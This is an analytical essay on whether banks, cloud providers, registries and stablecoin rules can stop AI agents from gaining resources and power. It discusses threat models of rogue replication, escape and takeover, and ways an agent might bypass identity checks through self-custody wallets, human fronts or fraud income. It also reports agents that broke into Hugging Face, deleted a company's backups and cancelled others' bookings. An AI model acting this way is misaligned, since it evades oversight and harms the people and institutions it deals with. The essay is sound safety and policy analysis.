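# Whether institutions can keep AI from gaining power through markets

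## What the gatekeepers of power are and what the question asks

One of the main arguments for calm about advanced AI is that past technologies gained influence only as people and institutions gave them money, hardware and authority, so even a highly capable AI system would need somebody to do the same for it. The best-known recent version is in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. If the argument is right, the institutions that control access to money, hardware and authority matter more than how capable AI systems become.

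An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, an email address or a payment account. Agents can already do some remote work, pay for services online, hold cryptocurrency and hire people through websites. These abilities make the claim less obvious for AI than it was for electricity, which could not seek access to markets itself. The question is whether banks, platforms, cloud companies and registries still control access when the applicant may be software, and whether they would notice an applicant they never meant to admit.

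### Capability, power and the gatekeepers

Capability here means what a system can do when somebody gives it the means. Power means the ability to change what happens in the world, which is close to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's "the ability to modify one's environment". A system that could design a better bridge than any engineer has a capability, but getting the bridge built takes money, land, a permit and a contractor who trusts the drawings.

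Writers disagree about what power mostly consists of. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, counts money and control of widely useful technology, such as computing, as power because they serve a wide range of goals. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people are powerful mostly because they have the authority and trust to get many others to work with them. On this view, an American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. The two accounts have different implications for AI, because money can change hands in a second, and an AI system might come to control a good deal of it while nobody regards the system as having any authority.

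A gatekeeper is an institution that can grant, refuse or withdraw access to money, hardware, work or legal authority. The main ones are these:

| Gatekeeper | What it controls | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and card networks | Accounts in ordinary currency and the channels that carry payments | Freeze an account, halt a transfer, often reverse a payment |
| Payment processors, such as Stripe | Whether a business can take payments online | Suspend a customer, cap or block spending |
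| Freelance platforms, such as Upwork | Access to clients, and the ratings that win the next job | Close an account |
| Cloud providers | Rented compute, meaning the processors on which AI systems run | Shut down a server, close an account |
| Company registries | The legal existence of a company, which can own property and sign contracts | Strike the company off |
| Courts | The enforcement of contracts, debts and property rights | Order a seizure, forbid an activity |
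| Licensing bodies | Permission to do regulated work, from medicine to running driverless taxis | Revoke the licence |

Legal systems do not currently recognise AI software as an independent legal actor, as Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. An AI system therefore cannot deal with a court in its own right and can have legal standing only through a person or a company. Liability usually falls on whoever developed, deployed or operated the software.

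### Identity checks, self-custody wallets and stablecoins

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks and some other firms to establish who their customers are. Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require financial firms to watch transactions and report suspicious ones. These duties turn banks into what *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) calls a chokepoint. Nearly all ordinary money passes through institutions that know their customers, so governments can use those institutions to monitor payments, stop them and freeze accounts. Governments have done this to combat money laundering, terrorist financing and the financial abuse of old people.

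Cloud providers developed without comparable duties. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, as firms in other industries already do. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the lawyers Slack, Duffy and colleagues compared these duties to those of the financial industry and noted that the draft also covered proxy services and domain name resolution (the service that turns a web address into a machine's address). The rule concerned foreign customers and was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy. Where no such rule applies, each provider decides how much to ask customers about themselves.

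Cryptocurrency removes the need for a bank, but not always for other institutions. A self-custody wallet is a cryptocurrency account controlled by whoever holds its secret key. The holder can open it without a bank or exchange, and nobody else can close it. Transfers are recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger with copies on many computers, and in general no single party can halt or reverse them. Marino and Juels acknowledge that this has limits. Exchanges, where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, can check identities and stop transactions, and so can companies that hold customers' keys for them. Past transactions on the Ethereum blockchain have also been undone at least once.

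A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency token pegged to a currency such as the dollar and usually issued by a company. In the United States, the GENIUS Act of 2025 governs these companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* explains that they need approval from a state or federal regulator and must hold at least a dollar of reserves for every dollar of tokens. *GENIUS Act Summary* (2025) lists two further duties relevant to gatekeeping. Issuers count as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American anti-money-laundering law, and they must be technically able to seize, freeze or destroy their tokens, or block a transfer, when a lawful order requires it. The statute, U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 27*, says such an order must come from a court or an authorised agency and be final and valid under federal law. The legal route to a freeze therefore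 starts when someone notices a problem and reports it to the authorities.

A stablecoin in a self-custody wallet is thus a mixed case. The holder needs nobody's permission to receive it or pass it on, but the issuer may be able to freeze it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an inter-governmental body that sets the worldwide anti-money-laundering standard. Its *Targeted report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) warns of criminals moving stablecoins directly between self-custody ("unhosted") wallets, with no regulated firm between the two parties. 21 Analytics, a vendor of compliance software, reports that some criminal organisations now issue their own stablecoins and advertise them as resistant to freezing.

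### What it would mean for gatekeeping to survive

The claim that institutions will keep AI in check has at least three readings, so people who make it and people who deny it can easily argue about different things.

On the strictest reading, gatekeepers refuse at entry, so the bank does not open the account and the cloud provider does not rent out the server. On a weaker reading, the account opens, but an employee or a monitoring system detects within some useful time that the customer is not what it claimed to be. The third reading is about reversal, the power to freeze money, evict a user, seize property or revoke a licence once somebody has decided to act. Cruise, a driverless taxi company, obtained a licence and then lost it, and Narayanan and Kapoor count the loss as a large part of why the company fell behind its rival Waymo.

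A gatekeeper can have one of these powers without the others. A freelance platform might admit every fake applicant and still do its job if it finds and removes them within days. A bank might detect a fraud quickly, but only after the money has moved to a self-custody wallet, where the bank cannot reverse anything. The ability to freeze funds helps little while nobody suspects the account. Reversal can also be partial, since closing an account prevents further use but does not recall the emails sent from it or delete the copies made through it.

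The question also leaves open how much gatekeeping has to achieve. To the objection that cloud providers, platforms and governments will prevent self-supporting agents, Qu and colleagues answer that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". Someone could accept that and still not be worried, because institutions have never eliminated fraud either, only kept it to a level that societies can live with. Whether a low level of self-supporting agents is acceptable depends on how much harm a few of them could do. Qu and colleagues expect it could be a lot, and cite early malware as a precedent.

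### Whose access is it?

How an agent got its access also matters. Most agents today have delegated access, meaning that an accountable person or firm holds the account and lets the agent use it. Qu and colleagues call these agents "delegated programs". A human sponsor supplies the accounts, the compute and the means of payment, and can shut the agent down by stopping the process or revoking the credentials. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which advocates giving agents their own finances, describes it as a defect that a human holds the legal identity, bank account or cryptographic keys behind each action. When such an agent follows its sponsor's instructions, no gatekeeper has failed, because the bank admitted a person who is now using a new tool.

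An agent can also exceed its delegated access by using genuine credentials for something its sponsor did not authorise, such as buying more than the task needed or opening another account in the sponsor's name. Identity checks are of little use here because the customer on file is the real customer. A spending limit helps, as does a sponsor who reads the bill. A gatekeeper can at least contact the sponsor, who can usually cut the agent off.

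An independent agent is one that no accountable person or firm directs or can readily shut down. Qu and colleagues describe a demanding version, the "self-sovereign agent", which works without real-time human oversight, obtains and spends its own resources, can move or restart on other machines so that no single party can easily stop it, and adapts when conditions change. They concede that no fully self-sovereign agent currently exists.

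They also treat independence as a matter of degree. At one intermediate stage, an agent's expected revenue over some period at least covers its operating costs (E[R] ≥ C_op), which include running the model, renting servers, paying transaction fees and redoing failed work. Such an agent might have plenty of money and still run on one company's machine or depend on one account that requires a verified identity. Whoever controls that machine or account can switch the agent off, however much money it has.

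The boundaries are not sharp. A sponsor may lose interest or disappear while the agent they set up keeps earning money and paying its bills. An agent with no sponsor may also find a human intermediary, a person who knowingly or unknowingly acts, signs or appears in its place. In the records, that agent would look exactly like one with delegated access.

### An agent rents a server for a month

Suppose an agent needs to rent a server for a month to do a task. One ordinary way to get it is through Cloudflare, which sells hosting and other internet services. In April, Cloudflare (2026) announced an arrangement with Stripe that lets agents set up hosting on behalf of their users. Cloudflare says the agent needs an account, a way to pay, and a token, which is a secret string that lets software give instructions to the service.

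The user logs in to Stripe, which vouches for the user's identity, and Cloudflare automatically opens an account if the user has none. A person must accept the terms of service, but no other step requires a human. Stripe could later refuse to vouch for the user, and Cloudflare could close the account.

Stripe asks the user to link a payment method and then sends Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never sees the card number. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider. If the user pays by card, the payment also goes through a card network and the bank that issued the card. The bank has already verified the cardholder's identity, and it can decline the charge, cancel the card and often get the money back.

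Cloudflare then hands over the token, and the agent can put its program online. Cloudflare can revoke the token and take the program down at any time, but it cannot undo what the program has already done.

Registries and courts have no routine role. If the customer is a company, a registry has recorded it and could strike it off the register. A court becomes involved only if somebody brings a case, and it could then order the company to pay or the host to shut the program down.

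When the agent uses its delegated access as instructed, all of this works as intended and an identifiable person answers for the server. If the agent instead exceeds its instructions and buys several times the capacity its user wanted, every institution involved is still dealing with a genuine customer and a valid card, so none has an obvious reason to object. The $100 limit may stop the agent, but otherwise the user has to notice the problem.

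An independent agent has neither a login nor a payment card. It would need a person to lend it an identity, or a host that accepts cryptocurrency and does little to check who its customers are. Qu and colleagues say that some cloud services already accept cryptocurrency. If the agent pays from a self-custody wallet, the payment bypasses banks, which have the most experience checking identities. A stablecoin issuer might still be able to freeze the funds, and the host can still shut the agent down if it has a reason to.

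Almost every dispute about gatekeeping concerns a step in this small purchase. People disagree about whether an independent agent could earn a month's rent, and whether an identity check would stop it or only make it find a willing human. The host might notice something odd within the month, but the server may look like thousands of others. Shutting it down stops the agent only if it isn't already running elsewhere, such as on another company's machines.

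It is also unclear whether the gatekeepers want to restrict agents. Cloudflare built its arrangement with Stripe to remove steps that a human used to perform, and it has introduced temporary accounts that let any agent put a program online within seconds. Cloudflare may be loosening its controls because agents are good customers. But the arrangement with Stripe also keeps a named user, a spending limit and a revocable token attached to the agent, which looks more like an updated form of gatekeeping.

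Finally, renting one server gives an AI agent very little power. The agent can use it to run a program, but the server does not enable it to sign a lease or persuade a ministry. People who worry about independent agents have to explain how many such purchases would add up to influence that institutions could not take back, and people who are not worried have to explain at which step this accumulation would stop.

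## The view that institutions will keep control of access

Narayanan and Kapoor expect this accumulation to stop early, because the people who control the most important things want evidence before they hand them over. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay is the fullest statement of the view that institutions decide how much power AI gets, but it is mostly about firms and public bodies that choose to adopt AI. It does not discuss freelance platforms or cryptocurrency, and it is hard to tell how much of its argument applies to agents that nobody adopted.

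### Why they would limit power

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's effects depend on power rather than intelligence, and they doubt that different species, or humans and machines, can be placed on a single scale of intelligence. People today have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have given them the power to alter the climate.

The worry about AI is that growing capability gives AI systems more power, and that more power leads to humans losing control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so they consider two other ways to prevent that loss of control. One is to keep capable systems from acquiring much power, and the other is alignment, which tries to ensure that even a very powerful system would act as its developers and users intend. They say that people who expect superintelligence are pessimistic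 about limiting AI's power and concentrate on alignment, while they themselves do the opposite.

They distrust alignment as the main defence partly because a model often lacks information about what its output is for. A model that writes a persuasive email is given nothing that shows whether the sender is selling a product or stealing passwords, but an email filter or a browser warning can still stop the theft.

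Their other reason is that many of the limits on AI systems' power "are (and should be) external to those systems", as they write in a September 2025 guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. An AI system cannot remove an external limit by improving its own design. For example, a model that doubles its skill at mathematics is no closer to holding a medical licence. The words "and should be" make the claim partly a recommendation, though. If banks stopped checking their customers, the prediction would have failed, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still say that the banks had made a mistake.

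### The controls they rely on

Supporters of this view take most of their controls from older branches of engineering. Auditing means assessing a system before deployment and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring means watching it in operation, so that a person can step in when it behaves unexpectedly. The principle of least privilege, from cybersecurity, gives each user or program only the access its task requires. A circuit breaker halts operations automatically when a measure crosses a preset threshold, as stock markets halt trading when prices fall too fast. Supporters also want designers to make an AI system's actions reversible where possible. They do not want a person to approve every action, because the approver tends to start approving everything without checking, or else a competitor who skips the step wins.

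The spending limit and revocable token on the agent that rented a server from Cloudflare are controls of this kind.

But these are mostly controls that a deployer applies to its own system, and an independent agent has no deployer. Someone else would have to apply them, and would first have to realise there was something to control. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a similar case, in which an obscure deployer's agent "escapes" and copies itself. They classify it as a misalignment risk and defer it to their discussion of misalignment, which never returns to the copies. There they make the more general point that existing institutional controls, from financial controls to safety regulation, provide several layers of protection.

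There are decent reasons to expect those layers to work. One is that gatekeepers lose money or business when they make mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to play a large part in keeping humans in control, since a badly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth running. They find that driverless car companies with weaker safety cultures did worse commercially, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The same reasoning applies to a bank that loses money by lending to an invented customer, or a freelance platform that loses clients because its workers are fake.

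Trust also takes time to earn. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner asks it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot ignores traffic laws or tries to steal, its owner shuts it down long before anyone puts it in charge of something important. Defenders can use AI too. Google, for example, uses language models to search open-source software for security flaws. And a gatekeeper that grants access by mistake can withdraw it, as regulators did when they took away Cruise's licence.

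Narayanan and Kapoor do not set this out as a formal argument. To cover an AI agent acting in markets, it would need four premises:

1. Every route to power passes a gatekeeper.
2. Gatekeepers can tell whom or what they are dealing with.
3. Gatekeepers want to refuse an AI system that nobody answers for.
4. Access stays revocable after a gatekeeper has granted it.

Some of the premises matter more than others. A gatekeeper can recover from some mistakes in granting access if it can always revoke that access and discovers the mistakes in time. But if there is a route to power that avoids gatekeepers altogether, their skill and motives make no difference to whoever takes it.

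*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the main published criticism, is relevant to several of these premises. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group that also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems soon outdo humans at almost everything.

### Routes that avoid a gatekeeper

The first premise is strongest where power depends on law or authority, because an agent has no legal standing of its own and cannot simply acquire the trust that makes officials obey a president.

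Access to money and compute is harder to control, because of self-custody wallets and hosts that accept cryptocurrency. An agent might also take access without asking. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related concession in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), which is that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They had human attackers in mind, but the point applies equally to an agent that breaks into a computer instead of renting one. The slow economic change they predict therefore does not protect against misuse. For that, they rely on the offence-defence balance (whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability) and on society's ability to build up its defences.

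The premise is false if "power" includes every dollar and every processor. It is much more plausible for large and lasting power, because using a fortune usually means buying property, hiring people or paying suppliers, and most of those transactions involve institutions. Testing it means finding out whether agents can earn money and obtain compute without a verified identity, and whether they can turn those resources into anything besides more compute.

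### Knowing who the customer is

Narayanan and Kapoor say little about identity, probably because a firm that deploys an AI system knows that it is doing so. But a gatekeeper in an open market often sees only an account. A freelancer's ratings show that the account has delivered good work, not who or what did it, and a human intermediary can supply the face and passport for an identity check. An AI agent could therefore earn a good reputation through its own work while the account falsely presents it as a person.

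A good record may not predict how a system will behave later. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to behave well during testing and early use but acts harmfully once it has enough power. They accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem and point out that defenders have the advantage of access to a system's internals. That advantage belongs mainly to developers, however. A bank cannot examine the model behind a customer's account, and it may not know that a model is involved.

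Even without deception, a record of finished tasks can leave out what a gatekeeper most needs to know. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an agent that got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. Its user might well have given it the top rating. In another case from the paper, an agent ran into a problem during a routine task at a company and deleted the company's database and all its backups. Few routine tasks need the power to delete backups, so the company had probably not applied least privilege, one of the oldest controls on Narayanan and Kapoor's list.

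The best recent evidence on whether defenders can also use AI comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was responsible. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* adds that the company could not use the leading American models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. The Trump administration had required limits on the American models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release.

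This counts against the assumption that defenders will have good tools, but it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice. They warned in 2025 that making models useless for security work would deprive defenders of a tool, while determined attackers would train their own models. The AI Futures Project objects more fundamentally that a defender's AI system might itself be misaligned and strike a deal with the attacker's. That would be a disaster, but it requires systems that have their own aims and can recognise a common interest and act on it.

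### Whether gatekeepers want to refuse

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give the best counterexample to the third premise. Social media companies could have made their recommendation algorithms safer, but market forces did not push them hard enough to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor say the contrast with driverless cars is mainly due to how easily harm can be traced to its source. When a car hits somebody, everyone knows whose car it was, but researchers still argue about what harm a social media feed has done.

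Gatekeepers differ in how much they stand to lose by accepting a harmful customer. A bank that opens an account for a fraudster may have to cover the losses, so it has a strong financial reason to refuse doubtful customers. A cloud company that rents a server to an agent receives the rent, and if the agent then harms a stranger, the stranger may never find out where the server was. The cloud company therefore has a weaker financial reason to refuse, unless the law strengthens it.

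Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is regulation. They cite steamboats, mining and meatpacking as industries where companies cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the cost. This is reasonable, but it changes the premise, because gatekeepers now want to refuse access only if governments have given them a reason. By May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were complaining of "sclerosis in the federal government" and of governments' reluctance to invest in resilience, by which they mean society's capacity to absorb shocks and limit harm. They warned that governments that keep neglecting resilience may be forced into more onerous and less effective restrictions.

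The AI Futures Project disputes the premise for a different reason. Narayanan and Kapoor look at cautious adopters such as hospitals and courts, but the AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Its example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025. X took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. A system that had to earn trust step by step should have lost some access after that. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that answering questions is not the same as controlling anything important, but the episode shows that an AI system can keep its users after a public failure.

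The two sides also disagree about doctors' use of AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their hospitals. In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. They add that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation still constrain what doctors do with the answers. The surveys evidently measured different things, and neither is much evidence of whether a doctor would let an AI system prescribe drugs. But they do show that staff can bring AI into an institution before its managers have formed a view on it. A separate objection to the premise that institutions will control access is that an institution may knowingly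 admit AI agents because its competitors do.

### Taking access back

The fourth premise holds for licences and accounts, but not for copied software, and not always for money in a self-custody wallet. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal for reversible actions helps when a system's designer wants people to be able to undo its actions. An agent's designer may not want that, and an independent agent may have nobody to redesign it.

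Dependence can also make a legal right to withdraw access hard to use. If one agent ran the payroll of a thousand companies, switching it off would hurt the companies first. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the extreme case of an agent that controls almost every consumer device, and say the real problem there is concentration of power. They therefore prefer resilience, with many defenders, several regulators and widely available AI models, over restricting powerful AI to a few firms.

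The AI Futures Project responds by asking whether a government that needed to tighten sanctions on terrorist groups quickly would find it easier in a world with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The question matters to anyone who relies on gatekeepers, because access is easiest to revoke when few places provide it. But Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about who should have AI models, not who should run payments. A country could have many AI developers and still route most of its money through banks that check their customers' identities. The objection applies if support for decentralisation extends to finance as well.

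### If AI becomes much more capable

These disagreements stem from a larger one about how capable AI systems will become. The AI Futures Project agrees that control without alignment is valuable while AI is close to human level, and that it might work indefinitely if AI never advanced much further. In 2025 the project expected recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, to begin within two to ten years. It argues that the comparison with ordinary cybersecurity fails after that point.

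Ordinary cybersecurity depends on three assumptions that people rarely notice: a company's spam filter is not working against it, its attackers will spend less than a government would, and hackers who escape arrest will not overturn the legal system that makes hacking a crime. The critics think a hostile superintelligence would violate all three. They compare the problem to espionage, where an agency has to worry about its own staff working for the enemy as well as about its passwords.

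The assumption about the legal system matters most for gatekeeping. A bank can freeze an account only because courts and police will enforce the freeze. The critics expect that superintelligent AI could influence the bureaucracies that make the rules. An AI that could get a rule changed would not need to deceive the bank that enforces it.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology that the criticism "mostly talks past us". The critics treat self-improvement as the crux, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it would not lead to superintelligence, because the external bottlenecks would remain. They also say that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

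The footnote seems inconsistent with the main text unless greater capability can weaken the external limits. The most obvious way it could do so is by helping AI persuade the people who run the institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit of persuasion should be at the human level. If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, a check that depends on a clerk's judgement is less independent of AI's capability than it looks.

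The two sides are closer on agents at roughly human level than the titles of their essays suggest. Both would want a bank to keep checking its customers, for example. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies", and in September 2025 the two groups were working on a joint statement of what they agree on.

### After the Hugging Face incident

Neither side appears to have revised its view since July 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, treats the attack as something that had obviously been about to happen and asks how many similar incidents remain undisclosed. Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay on government intervention two months before the attack, and they do not seem to have published a response to it by early October. A commentary in Fortune (2026), close to their view of AI as a tool,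 objects that talk of agents "going rogue" lets the companies that build them avoid responsibility.

Narayanan and Kapoor said in advance that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their thesis, because it concerns AI's effects and does not depend on capabilities stalling. That is a fair point about capability, but the incident also challenges their guide's claim that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were undergoing internal evaluations, and the one mainly responsible was a research model for internal use only. It reached another company's systems before any customer, bank or regulator had decided whether to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards, so better controls might have prevented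 the attack. But those controls would have had to be at OpenAI, because no outside institution had been asked to approve anything.

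## The view that capable AI could gain access without permission

The case against relying on gatekeepers does not depend on AI systems breaking in the way the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. People already earn money, rent servers and hire help over the internet without meeting anyone they deal with, and an AI system that could do a remote worker's job could in principle do the same. Banks and cloud companies could let this happen without deciding to trust AI, by continuing to serve customers as they do now.

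This argument challenges two of the premises Narayanan and Kapoor's view depends on: that every route to power goes through a gatekeeper, and that gatekeepers can tell whom they are dealing with. Its proponents disagree about how capable the AI system would have to be and whether cryptocurrency makes gaining access without permission much easier.

### An AI system that does remote work

The older form of the argument assumed an extremely intelligent AI. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a system with "cognitive superpowers" that could hack software across the world, manipulate people and quickly generate vast wealth. Few gatekeepers could stop such a system, but readers who doubt that it will ever exist can dismiss the argument.

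*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, argues that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. Karnofsky assumes an AI system with roughly human abilities and no body, which can do whatever a person could do from a computer at home. In his argument, the danger comes from the number of copies. Using a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that training the system takes about 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. So the developer could use the same machines to run several hundred million copies for a year each, a workforce equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent hardware for more copies.

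Karnofsky says in a footnote that AI systems could rent hardware through human allies or by posing as customers, since cloud companies rarely need anyone to turn up in person. The AI systems could sign contracts digitally and pay by bank transfer or in cryptocurrency.

Karnofsky argues that because people who own the servers can switch them off, AI systems would look for a "headquarters", or property where they can operate safely. A human ally could own it on paper, so the authorities would see a person with a lot of servers and perhaps a trading business.

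Karnofsky's essay describes two scenarios, and only the second involves AI gaining access without permission. In the first, which he thinks is more likely, people create a huge population of AI systems because it is profitable, and put them to work throughout the economy. In the second, people restrict human-level AI to a small part of the world's computing power. A single system then hacks a few servers, copies itself, recruits allies and starts earning money. Because all the unused computing power is for sale or rent, Karnofsky borrows a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

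The figure of several hundred million applies to the first scenario. It is the number of copies a developer could run on machines it already has, so it is a poor guide to how many a few escaped copies could afford to run.

### Rogue replication

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, calls the second kind of danger rogue replication. A system capable of it could acquire and keep the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, and evade attempts to shut it down.

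METR's earlier paper *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) had described a similar threat as "autonomous replication and adaptation". It listed three things that an AI system would have to do by itself:

1. Make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime.
2. Use the money, or other resources, to obtain more computing power.
3. Install itself on new systems and make improvements to itself.

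The copies could then pay for more copies, run faster, or possibly train more advanced successors. The list deliberately leaves out the AI system's escape from its developer, because a person might leak or steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A criminal could then retrain the stolen model to be better at all three tasks.

The later definition is harder to meet because it also covers gatekeepers' efforts to detect an agent and reverse its access, while the 2023 list is mostly about getting past an initial refusal of access. An agent that opens accounts under false names counts as capable of rogue replication only if it can keep enough of them after fraud investigators start looking.

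In November 2025 METR named rogue replication and AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold as the two main precursors of an AI takeover that it watches for. In an evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it judged that within six months AI systems were unlikely to reach that speed-up and very unlikely to become capable of rogue replication.

That judgement started from METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. A deliberately aggressive extrapolation for OpenAI's later models reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, cites METR for the view that autonomous replication would need a time horizon of weeks.

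METR also expected test scores to overstate the agents' abilities. It noted that earlier agents could solve hour-long programming problems but still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. Rogue replication would be harder than either, because police and fraud teams would be trying to catch the agent.

The forecast covered six months and assumed that the trend would hold. That period has passed and models have advanced a good deal since, so the forecast is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. METR's point about opponents is more likely to still hold, because a fraud team, unlike a programming test, changes its methods when it notices something suspicious.

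### What fraud could pay for

An independent AI agent would need an income, and some kinds of crime are well suited to an agent without a body. In business email compromise, a criminal poses by email as a manager or supplier and gets a company to send money to the wrong account. This mostly takes research and plausible writing.

Victims reported losing $3.046 billion to this fraud in 2025, up from $2.77 billion in 2024, according to Adams and Reese's *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, a law firm's summary of FBI data. The 2025 losses came from 24,768 complaints, an average of $123,000 each. One percent of that year's total is about $30 million, or roughly 250 frauds of average size.

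Qu and colleagues mention a model that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run under certain configurations. At that price, $30 million would keep about 3,400 AI workers running all year, and the entire $3 billion would support about 350,000. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would cost about $2.6 trillion a year, more than 800 times victims' total reported losses to this fraud.

These figures are rough. A dollar an hour may be too low for a model good enough to deceive a finance department, and criminals do not keep everything their victims lose. An AI system would also have to find new victims or take them from human fraudsters. But the calculation shows that fraud could fund an operation the size of a large company, though one far short of the population in Karnofsky's essay. To reach that population, the agents would need much more income or much lower running costs.

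Rohlf (2024), a sceptic who writes about computer security, comes to a similar conclusion in *AI Replication*. He thinks legitimate online work would probably earn an agent enough to keep running and to fine-tune itself for narrow purposes. A single reward for reporting a software flaw can be worth tens of thousands of dollars, which might pay for several months of computing. He doubts such work could pay for training new models. Cybercrime might pay for it, since he puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million.

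Rohlf points out that cybercrime is also likely to attract attention from the police and security researchers. An agent would therefore have to trade off growing quickly on a large income against going largely unnoticed on a small one. He adds that the threat of arrest, which deters some human criminals, would probably not deter software much.

He considered autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. One reason he gave in 2024, that no existing model could find and exploit software flaws in real time, no longer holds. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model has found and exploited previously unknown flaws on its own. His economic argument does not depend on models lacking this ability. He also notes that large models need specialised processors, which makes them harder to spread than the computer worms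 of the 2000s, which ran on whatever machine they infected.

### A wallet instead of a bank account

Karnofsky mentioned cryptocurrency only in passing. Qu and colleagues make it central, because an AI system has no personal identity to show a bank and needs none to use a self-custody wallet. They describe four levels on the way to a fully self-sovereign agent:

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
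|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts, compute and money from a human sponsor | The sponsor ends the process or revokes its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold its own funds and cover its own costs | The host shuts down the one machine or account it depends on |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies on other machines and pass on its keys, rules and memory | Hosts remove copies faster than new ones appear, or platforms change in ways it cannot handle |
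| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Change its own strategies, tools and code when conditions change | No single organisation can do it alone |

At the second level, the agent earns money and pays for its own upkeep. It sells work or trades online, and customers pay into its wallet. It uses this money to pay for access to a language model, servers and transaction fees, and keeps a reserve for bad weeks. It can do this without a bank only if the companies that sell those services accept cryptocurrency, as some already do.

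A second loop begins when the agent has saved enough to pay for a copy of itself. It rents another machine and installs the copy there, and the copy starts earning too. In the third loop, the agent tracks its profits, failures and account bans, tests a change to its methods, and reverses the change if results get worse. With all three loops running, the agent could continue without its developer.

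Who gets the money matters to the gatekeepers. Qu and colleagues consider copies that each keep their own earnings, copies that share one wallet with the developer, and copies that pay the developer a kind of tax on their surplus. They expect the shared wallet and the tax to appear first, because developers profit from them. If they are right, the first such agents will send money to a person, and investigators may be able to trace that person when they try to spend it. A shared wallet also lets the developer restrain the agents by withdrawing the funds.

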